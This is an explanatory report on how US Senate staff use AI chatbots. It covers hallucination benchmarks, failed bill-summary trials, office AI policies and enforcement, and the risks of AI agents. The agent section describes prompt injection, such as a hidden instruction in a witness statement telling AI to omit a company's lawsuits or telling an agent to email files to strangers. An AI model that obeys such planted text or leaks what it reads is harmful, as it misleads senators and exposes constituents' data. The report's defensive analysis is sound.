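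The last objection seems the strongest. Decker's data can't establish his conclusion that there was so far no need to worry about AI degrading Congress's quality, because Pangram analyzes only finished public text. It would not detect that the subcommittee asked a chatbot to suggest witnesses, or that the aide read a chatbot's summary instead of a report.

### Facts from a model's memory

Staffers told the Post that chatbots occasionally make up bills. Bills follow a very regular pattern, so a language model can easily imitate them. A made-up bill with a number, a sponsor and a title like the "Rural Hospital Stability Act" will look real. An aide can catch that error by searching for the number on Congress's public website, but a mistake about one provision of a real bill is harder to spot.

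When a model can't answer a question correctly, "I don't know" is a better response than a wrong guess. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, built a test called AA-Omniscience to measure whether models respond this way. The original had 6,000 questions on 42 topics and penalised wrong guesses. The current version has 3,000 open-answer questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

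The test produces a figure that the firm calls the hallucination rate, which covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly. A rate of 59 percent means that the model gave a wrong answer to 59 percent of those questions and declined or otherwise held back on the rest. It does not mean that 59 percent of all the model's answers are false.

Artificial Analysis measured that rate in November 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, the setting that lets the model reason longest. In October it measured 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. The rate can change a lot between versions. It was 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 88 percent about a year before, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro Boast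 Best-in-Class Multimodal Reasoning*, but the test has changed since.

#### A 40-fact briefing

Suppose an aide asks for a briefing that needs 40 separate facts, such as how many rural hospitals closed last year and which senators sponsored a bill about them. The aide supplies no documents and leaves web search off. Assume that the model gets 32 of the facts right, that it handles the other eight the way the models in the test handled questions they could not answer, and that each guess is independent of the others.

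| Model | Hallucination rate | Expected wrong facts | Expected gaps | Chance of at least one wrong fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% | 4.7 | 3.3 | Over 99% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% | 0.9 | 7.1 | 61% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 0.3 | 7.7 | 28% |

At 59 percent, the aide gets a nearly complete briefing, but about five of the 37 or so stated facts are wrong and nothing marks which ones. At 4 percent, the briefing is missing almost eight facts, which is annoying, but the aide can see what to look up. More than one in four of these briefings would still contain a wrong fact, so the aide has to check them too.

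The table is unfair to a model that knows more. A model that knew 38 of the 40 facts and guessed on 59 percent of the rest would make about 1.2 errors, roughly the same as a model that knew only 30 and guessed on 11 percent of the rest. A model can even have a low rate while knowing very little. On Artificial Analysis's list in September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate at 1 percent, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the best accuracy at 67 percent.

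Chatbots should often do better than this on real briefings, because an aide can turn on web search or paste in a source, and many facts in a briefing are easier than the test's questions. But search can return an outdated page, and an aide who skips the search because the first answer sounded confident is in the situation shown in the table.

Outsiders also cannot tell which row, if any, applies to the Senate, because the CIO did not specify the models. ChatGPT Enterprise could be running GPT-6.2 Astra or an older model, or using a lower effort setting, and the same uncertainty applies to Gemini and Copilot Chat.

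### Summaries of documents that staff supply

In the most relevant test in Congress, chatbots summarized bills poorly, even though having the document should remove much of the need to guess. According to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026), the Congressional Research Service tried six models on about 1,000 bills over two years, and its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee on 25 June 2026 that less than 3 percent of the summaries met its standards. Legis1 reported that the models produced 3,000 summaries in all, so fewer than 90 passed.

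The service judged accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, so the 97 percent figure does not necessarily mean that that many summaries contained a false statement. A summary could presumably fail by dwelling on a minor section or using a loaded word. The service has good reason to be strict because its published summaries go to every office in both parties, but an aide who wants to know whether a bill affects Medicare can tolerate clumsy phrasing.

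The result also partly reflects the use of older models. FedScoop reported that the service was already looking at AI for bill summaries in March 2024, and models have become much better since then. The service plans to compare ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity, Copilot and a Google product in a 12-month evaluation in fiscal 2027. Those results would be much more useful to Senate staff because they should cover the three companies whose tools the CIO approved.

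In March Wilson told House appropriators that the service is asking too much of AI. She said that no AI system can meet a standard of "100 percent accuracy or nothing", and that holding to it leaves expensive systems unused while thousands of bills go without a summary. She has a point about the backlog, because the realistic alternative to an imperfect summary is often no summary. But her argument is stronger for a draft that an analyst will correct than for one that goes straight to a senator. The Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service* records that Donfried said she was "not confident" in AI's accuracy for analysis and would prefer offices to ask her staff.

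She did see a use for AI earlier in the process, identifying which bills are heading for a vote so that analysts can summarise those first. A mistake there would misplace a bill in the queue, which is less harmful than misdescribing it.

RAND, a policy research organisation, tested AI systems on a related skill, judging how faithful a claim about a research report is to its source. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026), the systems had to choose among six categories, which separated, for example, a partly inaccurate claim from an unsupported one. They chose correctly 48 to 54 percent of the time.

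The systems scored near half, compared with about 17 percent for random guessing among six equally common categories. That score does not mean that half of what they write is false, because people can also find it hard to tell an unsupported claim from a partly wrong one. Still, it is a reason to read a report even after a chatbot has checked a memo against it. The researchers called their results preliminary and suggested trying newer reasoning models.

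Zachary Florman, communications director for Representative Laura Friedman, a California Democrat, used his own Gemini subscription and free time to build a bot that tracks bills coming to the House floor. It summarises each bill, lists arguments for and against, and gives page numbers so that readers can check the summary. "AI is not always accurate," he said in Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* (2026).

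Page numbers make false statements much quicker to find. They help less with omissions, because a reader can look up every page the chatbot cites and still miss a clause it never mentioned.

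## Who sets the rules for each office, and does anyone enforce them?

Senators and committee chairs decide most of what their aides may do with a chatbot. The Senate also has a chamber-wide AI policy, but it isn't public. Enforcement seems to be rare. In a Washington Post investigation published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, nobody the reporters asked knew of a formal penalty in either chamber for breaking the AI rules, and most of the staffers they interviewed did not know what the rules were.

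### The rules that apply to one aide

In the memo that 404 Media published, the CIO told staff that the Senate AI Policy and any policy their own office has both govern their use of AI. Suppose an aide wants to use ChatGPT to help with a floor speech. The Senate's rules determine whether the aide may use it for official work and what information to leave out, and the office's policy determines whether staff may use AI for speeches. If the office's policy is vague, the aide's supervisor has to decide whether, for example, a chatbot's outline is acceptable.

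An office's rules can be stricter than the Senate AI Policy but presumably not looser. A senator who told staff to put official data into Claude would not change which tools the Sergeant at Arms has approved. NOTUS reported in April 2026 that the Senate had no unified policy on how staffers use AI, which seems to contradict the memo. Both can be right if the Senate's policy mainly covers tools and data and leaves offices to make most decisions about which tasks staff can use AI for.

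Two aides preparing for the same committee hearing could work under different rules, depending on their party. Gary Peters's policy for the committee he chaired, for example, covered only the majority's staff.

An aide has to check several places to find all this out. In *Keeping Pace*, Wilson advised Senate staff to check the Sergeant at Arms' internal portal or POPVOX Foundation's online tracker, and then to ask their chief of staff about the office's own policy. Wilson has an interest in recommending her foundation's tracker, but it is also the only one of these sources an aide could read before starting the job.

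### Elissa Slotkin's policy

Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has given one of the most detailed public accounts of a senator's office policy on chatbots. She bars personal information from them, but in April she described the policy to NOTUS mostly as a matter of staff discretion. Each staff member, she said, was "personally responsible for whatever information you put in front of the senator".

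By August she had worked with her staff on a new, more specific policy, the Post reported. Her aides may use AI to "enhance and streamline" their work, but not to generate "final products" such as floor speeches or public remarks. They must take AI training, and the office carries out unannounced spot checks.

Under these rules, the aide with the insulin speech could probably ask ChatGPT to explain how insurers set prices, or to shorten a paragraph the aide had written. The aide could not ask for a complete speech and hand it to the senator. It is less clear whether the aide could ask for a complete draft and rewrite half of it. The training may cover that, but the published description doesn't.

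It is also unclear whether internal memos count as final products. Slotkin told the Post that she did not want "absolute schlock showing up in my memos", but both reported examples of final products are things the public hears.

The spot checks are the most unusual part of the policy, but the Post did not describe how they work. A checker could ask to see an aide's recent chats and look for constituents' names, which would be quick and fairly reliable. Detecting a speech that a chatbot wrote is harder, though the checker could ask for earlier drafts. An aide who used a private account on a personal phone could probably pass both checks. Still, Slotkin's aides know that someone may look, which gives them a reason to be careful that aides elsewhere seem to lack.

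Offices that don't want to write a policy from scratch can adapt POPVOX Foundation's template, the *Generative AI Use Policy*. It is stricter than Slotkin's reported rules in some respects and looser in others:

| | Slotkin's office | POPVOX Foundation's template |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches and public statements | Staff may not generate the final product with AI | A person makes the final editorial decisions |
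| Unpublished bills and internal strategy | Not reported | Staff may not enter them |
| Training | Required | Strongly encouraged |
| Finding misuse | Unannounced spot checks | Staff must report suspected misuse |

The row on unpublished bills matters most for the March approval. As far as the memo shows, an aide may paste a senator's unpublished amendment into an approved chatbot. An office that adopted the template unchanged would forbid this, along with entering private emails or confidential committee material. Its aides would again face limits similar to the Senate's 2023 ones, even though the Sergeant at Arms was paying for tools that can receive official data. The template is undated, so POPVOX Foundation may have written it before the approval.

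Each employee signs the template to confirm that they have read and understood it. That would at least deal with the ignorance that the Post found, but the template doesn't specify a penalty for not following it.

### Offices with a ban or no written rule

Wilson told AEI that some members have banned AI in their offices completely because the technology is moving so fast. NOTUS reported that some Senate offices prohibit AI but did not name them.

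A ban is easy to explain, and it spares aides from judging whether a letter contains too much personal information. It is harder to follow on a Senate computer, where Copilot may appear as a sidebar in Word and Excel, according to the CIO. Slotkin decided against a ban partly because she expected her young staff to find ways to use the tools anyway.

Strict offices may also feel they are losing out. A Republican press secretary told the Post that offices with looser rules had an unfair advantage, and that hers could "churn out so many op-eds" if it relaxed its limits. She had recently caught her press assistant using AI against the office's policy. Such an office can more easily notice the op-eds it didn't write than the mistakes it avoided, which could gradually push offices towards looser rules even if nobody decides the strict ones were wrong.

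The number of offices with a written policy is not known. One former senior Republican staffer in the House told the Post that his office paid for ChatGPT and Claude and let staff use them however they liked. A House office is supposed to have a policy before it can get Copilot. The Senate's CIO set no such condition in the March memo, so a senator's aides could apparently get ChatGPT licences even if their office had no rules of its own, though the Senate AI Policy would still apply to them.

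### Penalties and enforcement

In theory, House staff who break the AI rules can lose access to the tools, and their employer can suspend or fire them. The Post also listed fines and imprisonment. An internal policy can't create a crime, so imprisonment presumably applies only if someone also breaks another law, such as one protecting classified information. The Senate's penalties are not public.

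People familiar with House operations told the Post that they knew of no enforcement by the Chief Administrative Officer, whose spokesperson would not comment on possible cases. A spokesperson for the Senate Sergeant at Arms did not respond. The reporters interviewed just over two dozen of the thousands of people who work in Congress, and offices rarely publicise disciplinary cases, so there may have been penalties that none of the interviewees heard about. But if either chamber punished people often, at least one of them would probably know of a case.

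Formal penalties are also less likely because aides work for individual senators. The Sergeant at Arms can presumably close an aide's ChatGPT account but can't fire the aide. The senator can, but may prefer to handle the matter quietly. The press secretary who caught her assistant told the Post that they "had to have a very robust conversation", a kind of enforcement that no chamber-wide record would include.

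Catching violations mostly depends on staff reporting a colleague or themselves. Administrators of the approved products could check more systematically, because they can get logs and in some cases read chats. There is no public evidence that the Sergeant at Arms does this to enforce the AI policy, and many senators would probably object if it did. A senator's own office can avoid that objection by inspecting its staff's chats itself, as Slotkin's may do.

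Logs of the approved tools would also not cover personal accounts, where some of the riskier uses may occur. One Republican aide told the Post that he had put years of text messages and all his phone contacts into a personal Claude account. Claude built him a database of every reporter he had dealt with, including what he had pitched to them and which exchanges had gone badly. He also uses Claude to run the office's budget for mail and advertisements to constituents.

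The Post did not say which chamber the aide works in, so it is hard to tell which rules he may have broken. The Senate's CIO has not approved Claude for official data, which could well include messages to reporters about a senator's interviews. The aide presumably never asked the reporters whether he could share their messages. He knew that he should keep constituents' data out of AI, but said of the rules, "I don't know all of them."

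### Training and the proposed C-TECH office

In the episode notes of Highway to Hill, a podcast about Congress, Wilson warns about people in roughly this position, whom she calls "shadow AI users who don't know the rules," and about a lack of institutional training. The two problems are connected, because a rule on an internal website is little help to an aide who has never had a reason to look for it.

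Wilson told AEI in June that the chambers' IT offices have approved tools without providing much training. The Senate CIO's March memo did link to a Copilot Chat course. POPVOX Foundation trains staff in offices that invite it, starting with the chamber's rules and then the office's own. If the office has no policy, the chief of staff can use the session to discuss one. Wilson prefers these small meetings to large briefings, where staff often don't want to ask their real questions. For example, an aide who has pasted a constituent's medical history into ChatGPT is unlikely to say so in front of a hundred colleagues.

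In March 2026 Wilson asked a House appropriations subcommittee for $1 million to create a permanent office for this work, the Congressional Capacity and Technology Office (C-TECH). It would begin with six staff, who would train members and aides, hold office hours and write practical guides. She modelled it on the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, which the House created in 2019 or 2020 to do a job that no existing office did.

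Wilson testified that staff at every training she had given on Capitol Hill felt behind and were unsure what they were allowed to do. The House's AI Center of Excellence had no dedicated staff or money, and Microsoft provided the House's Copilot training. A company's trainers probably know their product very well, but they have little reason to tell an office that a competitor's chatbot would suit it better or that a task doesn't need a chatbot.

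C-TECH would be independent and nonpartisan, so it would have less reason to favour a product. Aides might also find it easier to admit a mistake to C-TECH because it would be separate from the office that approves tools. But Wilson proposed it as a House office, so Senate aides would still depend on the Sergeant at Arms, their own offices and outside groups.

The House Appropriations Committee does not appear to have taken up the proposal. The Congressional Research Service lists 18 amendments that the committee considered on 20 May, when it approved its legislative branch bill for fiscal 2027, and none of them would create C-TECH. The closest item to Wilson's request is support for a project on the software that House offices use to manage letters and emails. The list covers only amendments, so the committee may still have mentioned C-TECH in the bill's original text or in the report that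 accompanied it.

The bill left little money for a new office. It would give the House $2.1 billion, $26 million more than the year before, according to a summary by Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee. Members' office budgets would rise by $50 million, so the House's other accounts would lose a total of about $24 million. Members could spend some of their increase on AI training, but each office would have to arrange its own. As of 30 July, neither chamber had passed the bill.

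### What outsiders cannot check

A constituent who writes to a senator about a late benefit can't look up whether an aide may paste the letter into ChatGPT. Neither chamber publishes its AI policy or its list of approved tools, and most senators have not publicly described their office rules.

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency and sue if the agency refuses, but its definition of an agency excludes Congress. A reporter can use the law to request the Department of Agriculture's chatbot rules, but has to hope someone in the Senate leaks that chamber's policy, as happened with the March memo.

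Executive agencies also publish information about their AI use without waiting for a request. In December 2020, President Trump ordered most of them to keep inventories of how they use AI, and Congress passed a similar requirement two years later. An entry typically describes what a system is for and whether the agency is still testing it. The inventories leave out some national security work.

The Committee on House Administration asked several of Congress's support bodies for monthly updates on their progress in making AI inventories and posting them on public websites. The request did not cover individual members' offices.

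The public would learn little about the Senate from an inventory alone, since a line stating that aides use ChatGPT Enterprise for drafting would add little to the leaked memo. The Senate AI Policy would be more useful because it should show what aides must keep out of a chatbot, and perhaps whether they must check its answers and what happens if they don't.

Spending records are public, but they are hard to interpret without knowing the rules. POPVOX found a $300 payment in the House's records under the heading "xAI / Grok". Grok, xAI's chatbot, is not among the four that Wilson listed as approved in the House. An office may have broken the rules, or it may have had permission that outsiders don't know about. The Senate's records are harder to search because the Senate publishes them as PDFs.

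### Should the rules be public?

Wilson told FedScoop that the secrecy makes accountability very difficult. If an aide put a constituent's medical history into a chatbot, the constituent could complain to the senator but could not point to the rule the aide had broken. Constituents of other senators could not tell whether their senator's office had stricter rules.

Senate officials have given little public explanation for keeping the policy private. The closest came from the Intelligence Committee's Democrats, who cited security when they declined to discuss their own practices with the Times, The Spokesman-Review reported. There is a reasonable security argument for secrecy, though. Wilson herself described Congress's computer systems as among the most targeted in the world. A hacker who knows that aides use Gemini can send them a convincing fake login page, and could use the CIO's list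 of required precautions to see which ones are missing from it.

This is a good reason to keep the technical settings and risk assessments private. It is a weaker reason to hide the list of products, which the Times reported within a day of the memo and Hemingway largely confirmed in her testimony. It hardly applies to a rule against entering personal information, since publishing that rule would give a hacker nothing useful. Executive agencies also have to worry about hackers, yet they publish much of their AI governance.

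In her March testimony, Wilson formally asked House appropriators to have the Chief Administrative Officer publish the House's technology requirements, procurement guidelines and process for submitting a product. The Senate could publish the equivalent documents without revealing how it configures ChatGPT.

Senators could also object on grounds of autonomy, since each answers to the voters of one state and largely decides how to run their own office. If the Senate published detailed rules, reporters and opponents would ask every office whether it complied, and a common minimum could become a standard that no senator had voted for. An office policy might also reveal how a senator works or give a rival material for a campaign ad.

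These are better reasons for letting senators write their own office policies than for hiding the chamber-wide one. Senators can keep full control of their offices while the public reads the minimum rules that apply to every office. Slotkin has even described her own policy to reporters, apparently without harm to her office. Publishing the Senate AI Policy with the technical details removed would answer most of Wilson's complaint. It would do little for aides who don't know the rules, since they can already read the policy on the Senate's network.

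### Relying on companies that the Senate regulates

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have a lot at stake in the AI laws that senators write. In May 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, appeared at a Senate committee hearing. An aide preparing for the next such hearing could now use ChatGPT to draft questions for Altman.

The Post contrasted chatbots with human speechwriters, whom a lawmaker can summon or fire. A senator can drop ChatGPT too, but can't easily find out why it suggested one question and left out another. If it favoured arguments that suit OpenAI, even slightly, it could influence many offices without any aide noticing. There is no public evidence that this has happened in Congress.

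Senators have always depended on companies they regulate. They used telephones while writing telecommunications law, and their staff have drafted bills about Microsoft in Microsoft Word. These precedents are only partly reassuring because chatbots, unlike those earlier products, can generate suggestions for what a bill should contain.

Supporters of wider use argue that Congress would do its job worse without these tools, and some told the Post that it has to keep pace with the agencies it oversees. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent and one of the industry's loudest critics in the Senate, released a video in which he questions Claude about data privacy and AI's effect on politics. He told NOTUS that people need some feel for the technology before they can discuss it sensibly.

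Using a chatbot doesn't seem to have changed the critics' minds. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who has proposed stricter laws for technology companies, looks up demographic information with ChatGPT. Chris Murphy uses Claude but still wants strict rules to protect children from AI. These senators already had firm views, though, so a new aide who learns about AI policy mainly by asking ChatGPT would be a better test of whether using a chatbot changes opinions.

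The oversight argument is a convincing reason for aides to know the tools well, but a weaker reason to rely on them every day. An aide can learn where ChatGPT goes wrong by trying it on public documents for a few weeks, without using it for every briefing. Daily use needs another justification, such as the time it saves.

Congress could also build its own tools. According to the American Governance Institute's *Legislative branch appropriations documents*, Lorelei Kelly of the Public Good Group asked House appropriators to fund "public-interest" AI for Congress. Wilson urged the same subcommittee not to pay for custom models through the usual multi-year contracts, because the models would be badly out of date on delivery. Given how quickly commercial models have improved, she is probably right about models built from scratch. She proposed instead that eight of Congress's support offices share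 $650,000 for one year and each compare at least two products, so that none became tied to one company too early.

Senate aides can already switch between three competing companies' products if one of them gives slanted answers about its maker. Switching would help less on questions where the companies want the same thing, such as a limit on their liability for what a chatbot tells its users. An aide who compared ChatGPT's and Gemini's answers about such a bill would be using products from two companies that both have a stake in it.

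An office could bar its staff from using a company's chatbot for work on that company, or require them to write the first draft of anything about AI law themselves. POPVOX Foundation's template has no such rule, and neither does Slotkin's policy as the Post described it. Either rule would inconvenience an office very little, since most aides rarely work on AI bills.

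## Why are AI agents still off limits in the Senate?

Senate staff can't use AI agents for official work because the CIO has not approved any, as far as public reports show. NPR reported on 23 September 2026 that Senate offices had chatbots like ChatGPT but not more advanced tools. It is less clear whether a written rule forbids agents or they just lack approval.

### Is there a written ban?

The headline of Chen's September article on the Senate's AI tools describes agentic systems as banned. That may be right, but the CIO did not mention agents in the text of the March memo that 404 Media published.

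The CIO's assurance that Copilot Chat does not search email or shared folders on its own describes how that product works. It doesn't forbid staff to use a different product that can search them. The CIO probably included it to reassure people who were nervous about Copilot.

The unpublished Senate AI Policy could ban agents, but the Senate wouldn't need a ban to keep them out. Under the two-tier framework Wilson described to FedScoop, uncleared agents can't receive official data.

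Whether agents are prohibited or only unapproved makes little difference to an aide today, but it affects how the Senate could allow them later. The CIO could clear an unapproved agent in the same way as ChatGPT, but if the policy prohibits agents, someone would have to rewrite it first.

A ban would also need a definition of an agent, which is hard to write. Wilson counts Copilot in Word as an "embedded" agent, so by her definition the Senate has already approved one kind. When she wrote in spring 2026 that no parliament had formally approved agents for internal use, she must have meant what she calls autonomous agents, which can finish a whole workflow while the user is away.

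Approved products can also gain agent features. It isn't public whether the Senate lets staff connect Copilot Chat to agents, or whether the CIO would treat such an agent as part of Copilot Chat or as a new tool that needs its own review.

Two obstacles keep Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, out of official Senate use. It is an agent by almost any definition, since it can write a program, run it and fix the errors with little help, and the CIO has not approved any Anthropic product for official data. Approving Claude as a chatbot would remove only the second obstacle. An aide could presumably still try Claude Code at home, on a personal account and with public documents.

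### Preparing a hearing binder

A hearing binder is the set of papers a senator takes into a committee hearing. It usually includes the witnesses' statements, a summary of each, background on the subject and suggested questions. Suppose an aide has to prepare one for the hearing with the head of the hospital chain, and the agent has permission to use the office's email, files and web browser.

| Part of the binder | With a chatbot | With an agent |
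|---|---|---|
| Witness statements | The aide finds four statements and pastes in each one | The agent opens the committee's folder and reads them |
| The office's past letters to the chain | The aide searches old email and pastes in what seems relevant | The agent searches the mailbox and decides what is relevant |
| Recent news | The aide asks for news and opens the sources | The agent runs its own searches and follows links |
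| Questions for the senator | The aide asks for a draft and rewrites it | The agent drafts them from everything it has read |
| The finished document | The aide puts it together in Word | The agent saves it and could email it to the senator |

The aide might type a dozen or more requests to the chatbot but only one to the agent, asking it to prepare the binder for Thursday's hearing. The agent does the tedious finding, copying and formatting that a chatbot mostly leaves to the aide.

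But the tedious work has some value, because an aide who had to find every document knows what is in the binder and roughly what is missing. An agent might overlook a letter in which the senator praised the hospital chain two years ago, and the aide would have little reason to look for it. The senator could then hear about the letter from the witness.

The House's version of Copilot falls between these two. It can connect to a user's emails and OneDrive documents, according to The Decoder's *US House starts pilot program with Microsoft's Copilot AI assistant*, but the aide still has to ask for each step. The House has given an AI tool access to staff files without formally allowing one to act alone. The Senate's Copilot Chat, as the CIO described it, doesn't access staff files or act alone.

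### What could go wrong

Senior officials from 23 parliaments discussed agents in Rome in May 2026, at a meeting of the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), a worldwide organisation of national parliaments. According to the IPU's *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026), they identified three kinds of risk: an agent may expose information it has read, use its abilities beyond the intended purpose, or follow malicious instructions hidden in a document.

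#### Access to mail and files

An aide who uses a chatbot chooses what to paste in, but an agent preparing a briefing binder on hospitals, for example, needs standing permission to search for material. A Senate mailbox may contain constituents' medical histories, job applications and a colleague's confidential vote count. Most of this is irrelevant to the binder, but the agent may have to open some of it to find that out.

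The officials in Rome were particularly worried about papers that some users are allowed to read but not publish. An AI tool with access to unpublished committee material could break parliamentary rules by putting it into a document meant for wider use. In the binder example, a sentence from a confidential interview might end up in a question that the senator reads aloud on television.

One suggested remedy was to label sensitive documents and set AI tools to ignore them. The officials recognised that this only works if staff label documents consistently. It also requires the software to follow the labels, which Copilot Chat failed to do in early 2026. That fault would have been more serious in an agent that could also forward what it had read.

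#### Mistakes that nobody sees in time

Chatbots and agents can run on the same language models and make the same errors, but an agent can act on an error before anyone notices it. If a chatbot confuses two hospital companies with similar names, the aide has a chance to catch the mistake before using the answer, whereas an agent might build the whole binder around the wrong company.

Small error rates also add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 98 percent of the time, and the steps are independent, it will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only about 67 percent of the time. This is a simplification, because agents can correct some of their own errors and many errors are harmless, such as a badly formatted heading that an aide can fix in a minute. But some errors, such as sending an email to the wrong address, can't be undone.

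#### Hidden instructions in incoming text

A language model receives both its user's instructions and the documents it is working on as text, and it doesn't always distinguish between them. Someone can exploit this by putting instructions for the model inside a document, a technique called prompt injection. For example, a witness statement might contain an instruction, invisible to a human reader, for any AI system to leave out the company's lawsuits.

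This can affect a chatbot too, but the harm is usually a misleading answer. An agent with access to email could obey an instruction to send files to a stranger. Senate offices can't easily avoid the problem because they have to accept mail from anyone. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that congressional offices already use AI to sort constituent mail. An agent that also answered the mail would read text from thousands of strangers.

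### Limits that would make an agent safer

The officials in Rome proposed three safeguards: people should control the critical decisions, something independent of the agent should monitor it, and its work should be isolated so that a failure can't spread. The IPU stressed that before using an agent, an institution has to decide who will supervise it and at which points, not just mention human oversight in a policy.

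Most of the binder could be prepared under limits like these. The aide could copy the statements and letters into one folder and let the agent read only that folder. The agent could draft the binder there but couldn't send email, and the aide would check the draft before the senator saw it. This would be somewhat less convenient, since the aide would have to find the old letters. But the agent couldn't leak messages from the mailbox because it couldn't open it, and a hidden instruction to email a file would have no effect.

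The Senate's two tiers don't suit agents very well because they classify tools by data, and much of an agent's risk comes from what it is allowed to do. An agent that reads only published bills but can send messages from a senator's account might be cleared because its data is harmless, and still do considerable damage. The unpublished framework may have rules for this. If not, the AI Governance Board would probably need to add some before the CIO could sensibly approve an agent.

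Flaws in other software are another reason for caution about agents. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and web browser. It shared the model with more than forty organisations to help them find and repair such flaws. The executive branch was among the participants, but to POPVOX Foundation's knowledge, Congress was not. An intruder who used one of these flaws to take over an aide's agent could gain whatever access the agent had.

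An office might also come to depend on its agent. One parliament told the Rome meeting that two weeks earlier a supplier had switched off the model it was using, and staff had to find and test a replacement at short notice. If that happened to the Senate three days before a hearing, someone would have to make the binder by hand. The officials also worried about how junior staff would learn their jobs if AI took over routine tasks. Preparing binders is one way a new aide learns who matters in health policy and what the senator has said before.

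### Writing laws about tools that staff can't try

Critics of the current policy mainly complain that senators are debating how to regulate agents while their own offices can't use them. An aide can read about prompt injection, but may understand it better after watching an agent follow an instruction it should have ignored. The benefits of agents are also easy to dismiss for someone who has only used a chatbot at work.

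In the executive branch, by contrast, Defense Department personnel built more than 103,000 semi-autonomous agents in the five weeks from late March 2026, or nearly 3,000 a day, Wilson reported that spring. They used a version of Google's Gemini that lets people create an agent by describing it in ordinary language instead of writing code. The department allows the agents to do unclassified work such as drafting reports and processing financial data. Senate aides who oversee the department have at most a Gemini licence, and they are not approved to build such agents for their own work.

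The figure shows how easy the agents are to make more than how useful they are. Many of the 103,000 may be experiments that someone tried once. But an aide who has never built one will find it harder to ask the Pentagon which agents matter and what stops them from making a serious mistake.

Lobbyists and advocacy groups also already use agents to follow legislation and contact offices. Wilson argued that staff who know what agents can do will be better at assessing the mail these groups send with them. For example, 400 different letters about hospital billing might come from 400 worried people, or from one organisation using an agent to vary the wording. Staff can suspect an organised campaign without having an agent of their own, but it would help them to know how little effort such a campaign takes.

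These are good arguments for letting Senate staff try agents, but they don't require giving an agent the senator's email. An aide could learn most of what they need by testing one on published bills and old hearing transcripts, on a computer with no connection to the office's files. The case for connecting agents to real Senate data depends on how much work they would save, and there is no public evidence of that yet.

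A more practical argument is that aides may use agents anyway. The IPU reported that prohibition alone rarely works, because people whose official tools don't meet their needs turn to personal ones. One institution responded by building an approved set of connections to its systems, which staff could use even with unofficial AI tools. The IPU's finding is based more on officials' experience than on measurement, but it fits what is known of Congress, where one aide has already put years of text messages into a personal Claude account. An agent on a private laptop would be outside the Senate's controls, though it couldn't search a Senate mailbox unless someone gave it access.

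### Trials in the House and abroad

The House has moved closer to controlled testing of agents. In July 2026 a subcommittee of the Committee on House Administration, led by Stephanie Bice, an Oklahoma Republican, launched the House AI Innovators Pipeline for staff who want to build their own AI tools. Staff had already begun making tools to manage schedules, summarise bills and monitor the House floor. Participants get a secure environment and mentors from the House AI Center, according to First Branch Forecast's *Pipelines and Plans*.

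Some of these tools could count as agents. Wilson's examples of autonomous agents include one that watches a docket and alerts people to new filings. Similarly, the bot that Zachary Florman built to track House bills automatically monitors two House websites and alerts staff to updates. It is about as safe as an agent can be, since it works from public information. A tool that manages a member's schedule would require more care, because it would need information about where the member will be.

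The IPU wrote after the May meeting that parliaments were already trying out agents, and that some of those present had shared real examples, but it did not name them. This doesn't necessarily contradict Wilson's statement from a few weeks earlier, since a parliament can run a trial without formally approving agents for general use.

Neither chamber of Congress is known to have given that formal approval by early December 2026. The Senate may be closer to doing so than it appears, because some of the tools Hemingway's office was reviewing in April may be agents. Her example, an agent that books plane tickets, would be an awkward first choice because it would need the senator's travel plans and a means of payment.
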